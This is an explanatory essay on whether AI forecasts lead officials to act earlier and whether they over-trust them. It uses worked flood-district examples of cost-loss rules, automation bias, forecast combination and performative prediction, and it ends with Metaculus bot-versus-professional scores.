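# Does AI forecasting make leaders act earlier, and do they trust it too much?

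## What is claimed about forecasts, early action and over-trust

A forecast is a statement, ideally a probability, about something still unknown when a decision has to be made. AI forecasting produces these statements using models that have learned patterns from past data. For example, an official in a river district might read on Monday, while the river is still at its normal level, that a model gives a 60% chance of a flood on Thursday. The official then has to decide whether to move families, pumps and livestock right away. Moving them costs money that is wasted if the river doesn't flood, but if the official waits, the roads may be under water by Wednesday night.

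A decision is proactive if an official makes it before a harm occurs because they expect that harm, such as releasing money before a flood. It is reactive if the official releases the money only once the streets are flooded. Advocates of AI forecasting claim that better forecasts will move leaders from reactive to proactive decisions. Critics claim that leaders will over-trust the forecasts, relying on them more than their accuracy warrants, and will spend money or stand down because of forecasts that are wrong or overconfident.

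The claims that AI forecasts make leaders act earlier and that leaders trust them too much could both be true. An official can act early on a forecast that is too unreliable to justify acting. Over-trust can also delay action. If a model gives a 5% chance of flooding and the official therefore stops checking the river gauge, the response will begin only when someone phones to report a flood.

### Who promises earlier action

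Vendors make the most direct claims that AI forecasting helps leaders act earlier. In *From Reactive to Proactive*, an undated guide for finance leaders, IBM calls AI the key to moving from reactive reporting to proactive strategy. It advertises that early adopters have 25% lower planning and forecasting costs, 33% faster budget cycles, 4% higher forecast accuracy and 57% fewer sales forecast errors. These are the vendor's own figures, and it gives no baseline for them. They also don't measure whether leaders act earlier, since a finance chief could see all four improvements and still cut spending only after sales had dropped.

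A government example is FCDO's *UK launches new AI partnership to boost climate security*, a press release of 22 June 2026. In it the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office announced a partnership with the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, to support AI forecasting in parts of Africa, the Middle East and the Indo-Pacific. Work starts in the Philippines, which has a densely populated coast in the western Pacific typhoon belt. British experts will share data and models and provide technical training. FCDO's reasoning is that machine learning makes forecasts faster, more accurate and much cheaper, and that countries will then prepare better and suffer less damage. The first half of that is about models. The second half is about what people do with them, and it is the half in dispute. (FCDO is not betting on preparation alone: the same announcement puts £3 million towards disaster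 insurance, which pays out after the storm.)

Brown, the Met Office's acting chief executive, was more careful about that step, writing in *Turning science into action*, a blog post on the partnership, that forecasts make a difference only when they are "timely, trusted and actionable". AI can plausibly help with the timing, but to act on a forecast the recipient also needs a budget, the authority to spend it and somewhere to move the families. The Met Office is also asking for trust, which critics fear leaders will give too freely.

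Leaders may also wait for reasons other than a lack of information. *Anticipatory Innovation Governance*, a 2020 paper from the OECD's public-sector innovation team, argues that preparing for a crisis is worth far more than acting after it has struck. It also says that governments wait anyway because waiting spares them from having to justify a risky or uncertain intervention. A more accurate model does not remove that motive. Even if the flood official's 60% forecasts are perfectly calibrated, no flood will follow about four times in ten, and the official will have to justify the sandbags.

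Acting earlier is not always better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" in AI policy, where acting too early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Whether a 60% chance is enough to justify the spending depends on what the action costs and what loss it would avert.

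### Why anticipation is not prediction

Scholars of government call the broader ambition anticipatory governance. Leon Fuerth, a former national security adviser to US Vice President Al Gore, gave an early account of it in *Foresight and anticipatory governance* (2009). He defines it as a system of institutions, rules and norms for using foresight to reduce risk and to respond to events early in their development. He contrasts it with a reactive style of government that is slow to notice when a policy is failing and overlooks its best options until they are gone.

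Fuerth's system has four parts: a foresight system that produces alternative pictures of the future, a network that carries those pictures into the policy process, feedback, and an institutional culture open-minded enough to listen. For feedback, Fuerth suggests that every policy sent to the president arrive with indicators fixed in advance and a schedule of independent audits. Fuerth had seen foresight without the other parts. The US National Intelligence Council had been publishing long-range forecasts, some of them the work of hundreds of scholars over several years, but Fuerth could see little sign that they had affected the thinking of executive branch officials. This is an insider's impression rather than a measurement, but it bears directly on the early-action claim, because forecasts can lead officials to act earlier only if they affect officials' thinking.

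The political scientist David Guston came to the term through the oversight of nanotechnology. Guston (2014), in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'*, defines it as a broad capacity, spread through society, to act on many kinds of input and manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". Fuerth had government in mind, whereas Guston includes scientists, engineers and the public. Both definitions emphasize a capacity to act, and neither includes knowing what will happen.

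Guston (2010) points out in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* that the word "anticipate" comes from the Latin for taking something into possession beforehand, and is related to "capacity" and "capability". His research centre at Arizona State University therefore rejected prediction as a method, and gave people several plausible futures to deliberate over rather than one predicted future to pursue. In one workshop, its staff worked through scenarios with a laboratory that was building a device to find signs of disease before symptoms appear. The laboratory's researchers changed the focus of their work as a result, although nobody had told them what was going to happen.

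Guston (2012), in *The Pumpkin or the Tiger?*, recounts a BBC radio programme of January 1945 on which a caller asked about the technical uses of relativity. The chemist Michael Polanyi and the philosopher Bertrand Russell could think of none, a few months before the first atomic bomb. Polanyi later concluded that science is unpredictable and that nobody can steer it. But the chemist Frederick Soddy had worried about atomic warfare since the First World War, without knowing any mechanism that would release the energy. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had read H. G. Wells's novel about such a war, conceived of the chain reaction in 1933 and immediately wanted to keep it out of public view. Soddy and Szilard could take a possibility seriously, and Szilard could act on it, without assigning it a probability. Guston does not say that Soddy predicted the bomb.

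Guston chose this case knowing how it turned out, which is an obvious weakness. He would not have written an essay about a chemist who spent thirty years warning of something that never happened. Soddy also failed to persuade the public or colleagues such as Polanyi, so the case gives little support to the claim that early warning causes early action.

The OECD agrees with Guston and also criticises forecasts themselves. Its chapter on public-sector policy, *Anticipatory innovation*, says that anticipation means asking questions about plausible futures so that governments can act now to bring about the ones they want. It argues that forecasts extend the present in a straight line, and that readers given a range of outcomes tend to treat the middle as the real future and ignore the edges. It also quotes the scenario planner Pierre Wack, who thought forecasts dangerous because they are usually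 right but fail at the major shifts, when people need them most. The straight-line criticism fits a GDP projection much better than a modern flood model, which can give odds for several outcomes. Wack's point is harder to dismiss, because a long run of good forecasts is a sound reason to trust a model but can also lead an organisation to stop checking it.

Nerlich (2014), in *Anticipation and prediction*, traced the histories of these and related words and found no sharp line between their meanings. A model that gives a 60% chance of flood and a 40% chance of none describes two possible futures. But forecasting and preparing are judged differently. A forecaster does well if the stated odds match what happens, while a district prepares well if it ends up better off across the range of things that could have happened, including those for which no model gave any odds.

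In Fuerth's scheme, a better predictive model therefore improves only one of the four parts of anticipatory governance, the foresight system.

### Trusting too much, trusting too little

The critics' claim is usually worded too loosely. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a model is well calibrated, the river floods about 70% of the times the model gives a 70% chance of flooding. A model that gives a 90% chance when floods happen only 60% of the time is overconfident.

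Over-trust means relying on a forecast more than its accuracy warrants, given what the person could have known at the time. For example, an official over-trusts a flood model by evacuating a valley on its warning when most of its past warnings for that valley were false. Under-trust means relying on a forecast less than its accuracy warrants, such as by leaving the pumps in the depot despite a warning from a model that has been right about that valley for years.

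Automation bias is the narrower tendency to follow an automated output and miss or discount evidence against it, so it can occur only where such evidence is available. The philosophers Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite a 1992 flight-simulator experiment in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Although the cockpit instruments contradicted this advice, three quarters of the pilots shut that engine down, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist.

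Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the bias from a strong one. In the weak form, the user never consults the contrary evidence, as when the flood official signs the order without looking at the river gauge. In the strong form, the official reads the gauge, sees that it contradicts the model, and follows the model anyway. They regard the weak form as a kind of negligence and the strong form as an unwarranted transfer of trust. A rule that somebody must read the gauge before signing would help only against the weak form.

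Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's forecast even when it is more accurate than the alternative. For example, an official might drop a model after one false alarm and go back to hunches that have a worse record. Jovchevski and colleagues remark that only one of the studies that explain automation bias by over-trust mentions the opposite tendency.

A single bad outcome is not enough to establish any of these faults. If the model is well calibrated and the official acts every time it gives a 70% chance of flooding, the river will not flood about 30 times in 100, and none of those cases proves that the official trusted the model too much.

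The same holds for deferring to a model. Suppose a model calls floods correctly 85% of the time and an official 70%, with unrelated errors. The model is right and the official wrong in 0.85 × 0.30, or 25.5%, of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.15 × 0.70, or 10.5%. The model is therefore right in about 71% of their disagreements. An official with no other information should defer every time, but will still replace a correct judgement with a wrong one in about 29 of every 100 disagreements, and those are the cases that would reach an inquiry. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational, particularly where a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on a task they cannot check themselves.

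The main example Jovchevski and colleagues use shows how hard the line is to draw. In a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 trained pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue. Across 560 estimates made with AI help, they dropped their own assessment for a contrary AI recommendation 67 times. The switch improved accuracy in 29 cases and overturned a correct evaluation in 38. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias. But the pathologists also deferred to the AI in the 29 helpful cases, perhaps for the same reasons, and the split of 38 to 29 could be due to chance. The count of switches also excludes cases where a pathologist rejected correct AI advice.

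Their hypothetical example of a loan officer is stronger. The officer thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy and knows that the scoring system was trained on data with too few gig-economy workers, but defers to its high-risk label because the system has generally performed well. The officer had reason to distrust the label before deciding, so this would be over-trust even if the applicant later defaulted.

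People may also follow a model they do not believe. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools were especially reliable but preferred to use them because this lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. An official who follows the flood model to avoid blame may rely on it too much without trusting it at all, and a course on the model's limits would not change that reliance.

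### Whose decisions are at issue

Leaders here are ministers, officials, commanders, executives and managers who commit an organisation's money, staff or authority and have to answer for it. Much of the research is on other people. The evidence that Jovchevski and colleagues draw on comes largely from pilots, medical students and doctors, who use the system themselves and often decide within minutes. A minister usually sees a forecast as a line in a briefing, after advisers have argued over it, and may have days to decide and an election to consider.

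These differences could increase or reduce over-trust. Advisers may catch an error that a lone pilot would miss, or they may remove the uncertainty from a forecast before the minister sees it. Studies conflict on whether experience helps. In one study of mammogram reading, less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the AI system, but in a study of cockpit automation, experienced pilots were more likely to miss problems that the system had not flagged.

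## When a forecast should change a decision

The case for acting early on AI forecasts depends on five premises, and a different kind of evidence bears on each.

1. The forecast is accurate enough, and arrives early enough, to be worth acting on. Accuracy records test this by comparing what a model forecast with what then happened.
2. The leader believes the forecast to the right degree. Laboratory experiments measure how far people move towards a model's advice, and experiments with officers, officials and executives check whether people in such jobs behave the same way.
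3. Some early action would prevent or reduce the harm. Field trials test this by comparing people who received early help with people who did not.
4. The leader has the authority, the money and the incentive to act. The evidence here comes from records of deployed systems and from case reports, and it includes the awkward fact that voters tend to reward relief more than prevention.
5. Acting early beats acting late. Only a trial that compares early help with the same help given later can settle this, because a comparison with no help at all shows just that help is useful.

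All five have to hold at once, and a more accurate model helps only with the first.

### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have a simple rule for when to act, which Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, trace to work by Thompson in 1952. Suppose early action costs C and prevents a loss L that a flood would otherwise cause. An official who acts pays C whatever the river does. An official who does nothing pays L if the flood comes and nothing if it doesn't, which averages pL when the probability of a flood is p. Acting is cheaper when C is less than pL, so the official should act when

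p > C/L.

Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020) derive the same rule in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast* for an organiser who may have to cancel a Saturday event because of the weather. They call it the simplest formulation that captures the trade-off and do not claim that it is realistic.

If moving families, pumps and livestock out of a river district costs 2 million and prevents a loss of 10 million in a flood, the threshold for acting is 2/10, or 20%. A 60% chance of a flood on Thursday is well above that, and a 25% chance would also be enough.

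Now suppose that floods come in 10% of years, and that the district has a model which gives a plain alarm or no alarm. The model catches 80% of floods and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other years. Over 100 typical years the record looks like this:

| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 years | 9 years |
| No alarm | 2 years | 81 years |

A district that never acts loses 10 million in ten of those years, or 1.0 million a year. One that acts every year pays 2.0 million a year. If the district acts on the alarms, it pays 2 million in 17 years and loses 10 million in the two years when the model misses a flood, which comes to 0.54 million a year. A perfect forecast would cut the cost to 0.2 million a year, because the district would pay for protection only in the ten flood years.

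Only eight of the 17 alarms precede a flood, so an alarm means a 47% chance of one. The official should still act on it, since 47% is well above the 20% threshold. The model is useful despite its nine false alarms because protection costs much less than a flood.

### What over-trust and under-trust cost

Suppose instead that the only measure that works costs 6 million. The threshold rises to 60%, so an alarm, which means a 47% chance of a flood, no longer justifies acting. A leader who treats the alarm as certain compares 6 million with 10 million and acts every time. The total is then 17 × 6 million for the measures plus 2 × 10 million for the missed floods, or 1.22 million a year, compared with 1.0 million with no forecast at all. The model is as accurate as before, and the extra cost comes entirely from reading 47% as 100%. The cost is the same if the cheaper measure does exist but the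 leader, sure that a flood is coming, orders the expensive one.

Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives a general test for when acting on alarms can beat never acting. If s is the share of years with a flood, the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate must exceed

[C/(L − C)] × [(1 − s)/s].

The district's model has a ratio of 0.8/0.1, or 8. If the measure costs 2 million, the ratio must exceed 2.25 to justify acting on an alarm, and it does. If the measure costs 6 million, the ratio must exceed 13.5, so acting on every alarm loses money.

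Watching the river gauge can still be worthwhile when the model gives no alarm. In the same figures, floods come in two of the 83 years without an alarm, a chance of 2.4%. That is too low to justify spending 2 million, but it justifies any measure that would avert the loss for less than about 240,000. Paying somebody to watch the gauge, with pumps on standby, might well qualify.

Trusting a model too little also raises costs. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* adds a compliance rate to the cost-loss model, which is the probability that somebody acts on a warning. If the district acts on only half its alarms, chosen at random, its average cost with the 2 million measure is 0.77 million, halfway between the cost of always following the model and the cost of having none. Ignoring every alarm raises the cost to 1.0 million, the same as having no model. Over-trust is more dangerous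 in this simple setting because it can raise the cost above that level.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

A forecast's value depends on the cost of protection (C) and the loss that protection would prevent (L). Forecasters measure this as relative economic value, which is the saving from a forecast divided by the saving from a perfect one. Zero means the forecast does no better than the best fixed policy of always or never acting. The district's model saves 0.46 million of a possible 0.80 million, a value of 0.575. According to CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, the value peaks for users whose cost-loss ratio equals the frequency of the event. If protection cost the district 1 million instead of 2 million, the same model would have a value of 0.70.

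The forecast's value can also be negative. For the leader who pays 1.22 million, it is −0.55. When the value is negative, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts advises users to ignore the forecast and base the decision on the long-run frequency alone.

AI weather models are now scored this way. Price and colleagues, who built the GenCast model at Google DeepMind, imagine a once-in-seven-years heatwave for which staging relief supplies costs a twentieth of the harm to public health, so the threshold for acting is a 5% probability. For a forecast one day ahead, GenCast had 1.9 times the relative economic value of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of simulations started from slightly different conditions. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), on an AI model that forecasts extreme rain up to six hours ahead, applies the same framework. For each cost-loss ratio, it tries every attainable probability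 threshold and reports the best value. These scores are for a user who always acts at the best threshold, so they are an upper limit on what a real official would gain.

A more accurate model isn't always more useful. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, compared an AI weather model with ECMWF's ensemble on simulated decisions about protecting crops from frost, protecting people from heat, and promising wind power to the grid. Some differences between the models appeared only when the forecasts were used to make decisions, and the ranking could change even between tasks that seemed similar. Raeth and Ludwig also measured the gap between the cost a user would expect if they trusted the forecast and the cost they would end up with. In the flood district, an official who assumes that a flood will follow every alarm and never come without one expects to pay 0.34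 million a year for protection but pays 0.54 million.

Raeth and Ludwig had to invent their cost functions because they couldn't find a published one for any weather decision. They suggest that real ones may be commercially or politically sensitive. Unless an organisation has written down how bad it thinks a false alarm and a missed flood would be, an outsider can't easily tell whether its leaders acted too early, too late or at the right time.

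Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes*, found a similar dependence on costs when they compared ECMWF's physics-based and AI systems for individual cities. In some Southern European cities, the physics-based system was the better choice when protection was cheap, because it caught more of the events. When protection was expensive, the AI system was better because it raised fewer false alarms. A mayor who chooses between them on accuracy alone, without considering the cost of protection, could therefore buy the wrong one.

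Most of this research assumes that users behave sensibly. *The economic value of weather forecasts*, a systematic review of 175 journal articles and 15 policy reports, found that most studies used theoretical models, fewer were observational, and experiments were the least common. The literature is therefore a good guide to what an ideal user could gain, but not to what leaders do. Estimates of the benefit also varied by several orders of magnitude, even within a single subsector.

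### Partial protection and the option to wait

The basic rule assumes that early action prevents the whole loss. Sandbags seldom do. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) gives the rule for partial protection. Let M be everything the district pays if it acts and the flood still comes, including the cost of acting. The district should act when

p > C/(L + C − M).

The denominator of that fraction is the loss that the action averts. If the 2 million measure saves 5 million of the 10 million, M is 7 million and the threshold rises from 20% to 40%. An alarm, at 47%, still justifies acting. If the measure saves only 4 million, the threshold is 50% and an alarm no longer justifies acting. A district leader who has a good forecast and reads it correctly can therefore still be right to do nothing, because the available action would avert too little of the loss.

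The rule also omits the option of waiting for another forecast, which usually arrives the next day. Jewson and colleagues extend the model to include it. In their example, the organiser can cancel on Thursday for a small fee, or wait for Friday's more accurate forecast and risk a larger fee. The choice depends on two probabilities that an ordinary forecast doesn't provide: the chance that Friday's forecast will be bad enough to justify cancelling, and the chance of bad weather if it isn't.

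On Monday, a model gives a 34% chance of a flood, and acting costs 2 million. Acting on Tuesday will cost 3 million, but the forecast will be more informative by then, with a 40% chance of showing a 70% risk and a 60% chance of showing a 10% risk. If the official waits and acts only on the 70% forecast, the expected cost is 0.4 × 3 million for acting, plus 0.6 × 0.1 × 10 million for a flood after the 10% forecast. The total is 1.8 million, less than the 2 million for acting on Monday, so waiting is better even though 34% is well above Monday's threshold of 20%. If acting on Tuesday costs 4 million instead, the expected cost of waiting is 2.2 million, and the official should act on Monday.

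Waiting is reasonable when delay does little harm and the next forecast will be much better. In Jewson and colleagues' model, acting early is never worthwhile unless it costs less than acting late. When they tested their method on real temperature forecasts, it led to better decisions overall than three simpler strategies, though for some settings the best of those strategies beat it. An observer who knows only the date of a decision cannot tell whether the leader delayed out of the reactive habits that advocates complain about or correctly judged that the next forecast was worth waiting for.

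### How much weight to give the model

The official also has a view of the river. Bates and Granger worked out in 1969 how to combine two forecasts, as *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of this research, recounts. Let m be the variance of the model's errors (their average square, if the model is not biased), h the variance of the human's errors, and c their covariance, which is large when the two tend to make the same mistakes. If the model gets weight w and the human 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

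w²m + (1 − w)²h + 2w(1 − w)c.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight with the smallest error:

w = (h − c)/(m + h − 2c).

Suppose the model and the official both forecast the height of the flood crest, and their error variances are m = 4 and h = 12, with errors measured in tenths of a metre. The model is then typically off by 20 centimetres and the official by about 35. If their errors are unrelated, c is 0 and the model's weight, w, is 12/16, or 0.75. When the model forecasts a crest of 5.0 metres and the official expects 4.2, the best estimate is 4.8. Its error variance is 3, compared with 4 for the model alone, so the official's judgement improves the forecast even though the official is much less accurate than the model.

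With c = 4, the weight is 8/8, or 1, so the official should adopt the model's figure outright. When the covariance equals m, the official's error is the model's error plus some unrelated noise. This would be the case if the official read the same rainfall data as the model and then added some guesswork. Averaging the two figures would put some of that guesswork back into the forecast.

Leaders are therefore sometimes right to defer fully to the model, so full deference doesn't by itself show that they trust it too much. In laboratory studies, psychologists measure the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves from their own estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. The formula gives the benchmark for that weight. Moving the whole distance is a mistake only if the person's own estimate contained information that the model lacked.

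An official's agreement with a model's forecast is often weaker evidence than people think. Clemen and Winkler (1986) note that experts' errors tend to be correlated because experts share information. An official who sees the model's output before forming a view will probably share even more of its errors. Organisations that want a useful human check should therefore ask for the official's estimate before showing them the model's.

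Nobody in the district will know c, because with a flood every ten years, an official sees perhaps three or four in a career. Statisticians have the same trouble even with far more data. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) describes the "forecast combination puzzle", the repeated finding that simple combinations beat sophisticated ones in practice. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) discusses one explanation, which is that if equal weights happen to be best, estimating the weights from a limited sample can only add noise.

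Equal weights are a poor choice here, though, because the model is much more accurate than the official. They give an error variance of 4 if the errors are unrelated, which is no better than the model alone, and 6 if c = 4. Full deference to the model gives 4 in both cases, and ignoring it gives 12. Compared with the best weighting, full deference loses a little if the official has independent knowledge and nothing otherwise. When a model has a clearly better record and nobody knows what the human adds, deferring too much is safer than deferring too little.

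The formula assumes that both forecasts are unbiased and that their error variances stay the same, and it describes only average performance. If the official knows that a gate on the upstream dam jammed this morning, and the model has no data on the gate, then the model's usual record is no guide to its error today. The formula also treats a forecast 30 centimetres too high as equal to one 30 centimetres too low, although the low forecast is more dangerous for people living beside the river. Even an official who fully accepts the model's forecast of the water height still has to weigh the harm and expense of evacuating against what a flood would destroy.

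### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can change the event it predicts. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting could not work, because an authoritative forecast changes what people do and so changes the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts the argument and its later history. If a traffic app predicts that a road will be empty, drivers can make the forecast wrong by switching to that road. Recommendations can have the opposite effect, because people watch the videos a platform shows them on the prediction that they will like them. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues introduced the problem to machine learning, using the term performative prediction for predictions that influence their own target.

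In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, partly answered Morgenstern by showing that there is always a forecast that stays accurate after people react to it, as long as the outcome responds to the forecast continuously, without jumps. Suppose a model publishes the chance of flood damage, and the district prepares more thoroughly the higher the number. Without any warning the chance is 60%, and every ten points on the forecast lower it by five points. If the model publishes 60%, preparation cuts the chance to 30% and the forecast is wrong. The model can instead publish an accurate forecast of 40%, because preparation then cuts the chance to exactly 40%.

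When a leader follows the cost-loss rule, the chance of damage changes abruptly at the forecast that triggers action. For example, a district might do nothing when the forecast chance of damage is below 20% and act fully when it is 20% or higher. If acting cuts the actual chance of damage from 60% to 5%, any forecast below 20% would leave that chance at 60%, and any forecast of 20% or more would lower it to 5%, so no forecast could match the chance of damage that results.

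In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a model can learn to be calibrated by choosing its forecasts partly at random, even when a small change in the forecast sharply changes the outcome. In the district, the model could forecast just under 20% on about 27% of dangerous occasions and exactly 20% on the rest. Damage would then follow 20% of the time on average, matching the forecasts, but the district would be left unprotected on more than a quarter of those occasions for no good reason.

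Perdomo reaches the same conclusion and shows that a forecast can pass every calibration test yet explain none of the variation in outcomes. If a bank's depositors panic with exactly the probability that a regulator publishes, a forecast of 50% would be perfectly calibrated but no better than a coin toss at predicting whether they panic. A forecast of zero would also be calibrated, and it would save the bank by preventing the panic.

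The cost-loss rule requires the chance of a flood if nobody acts. Moving pumps and families can reduce the damage but doesn't change how much rain falls upstream, so a flood model should forecast the height of the river and leave the damage to a separate calculation. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) makes a similar distinction for models in general, between the outcome expected without the system and the outcome once people use it.

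Engineers can easily lose this distinction when they retrain a model on recent data. If the district's model is trained on damage records and forecasts 60%, the district acts, and damage follows only 5% of the time. After retraining on those results, the model forecasts 5% for the same conditions. The district then stands down, damage becomes more frequent, and the next retraining returns the forecast to 60%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a theorem showing that repeated retraining settles down if the world responds weakly enough to the model and the measure of the model's error meets certain conditions. With the gradual response described earlier, the forecasts would run 60%, 30%, 45%, 37.5% and so on towards 40%. With a trigger, they would keep alternating between 60% and 5%.

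The objection is much stronger when the forecast is about human behaviour. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) argues that performative effects occur whenever a prediction concerns people, and that influence is sometimes the purpose, as when doctors predict a disease in order to prevent it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) includes self-fulfilling prophecies among these effects. Such prophecies make over-trust especially hard to detect. If banks withdraw credit from every firm that a model expects to fail, more of those firms will fail, and the model's record will seem to justify the banks' trust in it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a model in this position to an echo chamber, because the data it generates never contradict it.

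### Prevention that looks like a false alarm

Even when a forecast doesn't change the hazard itself, successful action removes the visible evidence that it was needed. If the district's measures work perfectly throughout the 100 years in the earlier example, residents see 17 alarms, none followed by damage, and two years of ruinous flooding, both without an alarm. The model has saved 46 million, but to residents it appears worse than useless.

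Repeated false alarms could undermine both the premise about belief and the one about incentives. Olivetti and colleagues include the resulting loss of trust in their measure of a forecast's value, and the compliance rate in Roulston and Smith's model shows the damage that loss would do. A mayor facing re-election may also struggle to justify having acted in 17 years that turned out dry.

Recording the hazard separately from the harm can show that an alarm was correct even when preventive action worked. If the gauge shows that the river rose above the old bank and the barriers held, the alarm was correct, and residents can check the mark themselves. This works well for floods, storms and heat, but badly for riots, bank runs and wars, which have no gauge and where the preventive action may have changed the hazard itself. In those cases, a leader has to compare places that acted with similar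 places that did not, or accept that nobody will know whether a particular action was necessary.

### Events without precedent

Forecasts are least reliable for the events that leaders fear most, partly because those events are rare. If the district uses the same model, with its 80% hit rate and 10% false-alarm rate, for a flood that comes once in 100 years, only about 7.5% of alarms are correct. If the costs stay at 2 million and 10 million, acting on every alarm costs 0.234 million a year, more than twice the 0.1 million from never acting. Stephenson shows that, as events become vanishingly rare, a forecast can lower average losses only if it gives warnings much less often than the events occur. Hit rates also typically fall for more extreme events.

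But rarer floods are usually bigger. If the hundred-year flood would destroy 100 million, the threshold for acting drops to 2%, and an alarm that is right 7.5% of the time is well worth acting on. Leaders may also care more about avoiding ruin than about the average loss. In Stephenson's simulated example, where a hazard occurs on one day in 30 and protection costs a tenth of the loss, average cost was lowest at a false-alarm rate of 8%, but very large monthly losses were best limited at a rate of 23%. A government that couldn't survive the worst case therefore has good reason to accept many more false alarms than would minimize its average cost.

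A leader can't apply this rule directly if nobody knows the probability. A model trained on past floods has to extrapolate to predict one larger than any in its data. Checking whether events it gives a 2% chance really happen about 2% of the time would take hundreds of comparable cases, and no such record exists. The leader can still use the rule in reverse, by asking whether the chance could plausibly be as high as C/L. The answer may be clear without any model if the precaution is cheap and the possible loss is enormous. It won't be clear if the precaution is expensive, and a precise-looking figure from a model could then do real harm if people stop debating the decision because of it.

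### Whether prediction narrows the choice

Critics who study anticipatory governance argue that even an accurate forecast can restrict what leaders consider. *The Anticipatory Governance of Sustainable Futures* (Muiderman, 2022) sorts the field into four approaches. The first estimates probable futures to plan and reduce risk. The second prepares for several plausible futures. The third brings people together to imagine and create alternatives. The fourth examines how pictures of the future serve political ends in the present.

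Muiderman then looked at practice, including twelve climate-related processes across West Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia and Central America. Most practitioners mixed the approaches, but the resulting policies were still technocratic and focused on prediction. Organisers who asked people to describe the futures they wanted often fitted the answers into existing policy frameworks. Muiderman concludes that this closes off fundamentally different futures and may reinforce the status quo, particularly where the work relies on Western science, technology and funding.

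The cost-loss rule is open to this criticism because it compares only the actions someone has entered. The district can use it to decide when to move the pumps, but moving the village is left out unless someone adds that option. A good forecast may even weaken the case for relocation. Suppose relocation would cost 9 million once and end the flood losses. Without a forecast, it would save 1.0 million a year and pay for itself in nine years. With the model, flooding and protection together cost only 0.54 million a year, so relocation would take nearly 17 years to pay off.

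Defenders can fairly answer that this benefits people who would rather stay, because they can now do so at lower cost. Defenders can also add relocation to the options and run the calculation again. Whether that is enough depends on who chooses the options and whose losses go into L. A better model will not correct L if it counts damaged buildings but leaves out the fear of sleeping beside the river.

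Muiderman's evidence supports a narrower claim than critics sometimes make. The cases are foresight exercises in climate and food policy, where prediction was one influence alongside donors' requirements and existing plans. They show that the resulting policy was often oriented toward prediction even when participants had discussed other futures. They can't show that the same governments would have chosen more boldly without forecasts, and organisers fitted people's answers into policy frameworks that already existed.

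## Accuracy records: how far AI forecasts deserve trust

Whether leaders trust AI forecasts too much depends on how accurate the forecasts are, and their accuracy on questions about politics and business improved sharply between 2025 and 2026. An official who treated the best AI systems as equal to professional forecasters would have been trusting them too much in mid-2025 but would have been about right a year later.

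### Scoring a forecast

Contest organisers score each forecast once the outcome is known, then average a forecaster's scores over many questions. The best-known measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A model that gives a 70% chance of a flood scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if the flood comes and 0.7², or 0.49, if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

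The Brier score penalizes overconfidence. If the real chance of a flood is 60% on each of many occasions, a forecaster who gives 60% every time averages 0.24. One who gives 90% every time averages 0.33, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with people, reports its results on an index where higher scores are better. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains that a perfect forecaster would score 100 and one who always answers 50% would score 50. Someone who gave 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't would score 68.9.

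The forecasting website Metaculus compares the forecasts of people with those of bots, which are programs built on language models. On a yes-or-no question, it divides the probability the bots gave to what happened by the probability the people gave it. The bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the result. If the people gave the outcome 50%, the bots lose about 20 points for giving it 41% and about 0.2 points for giving it 49.9%.

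### The results in 2026

In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus had 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so that luck on the shared questions could not affect the selection. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared the bot team with the professionals.

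Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question for each season:

| Season | Bots against professionals | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

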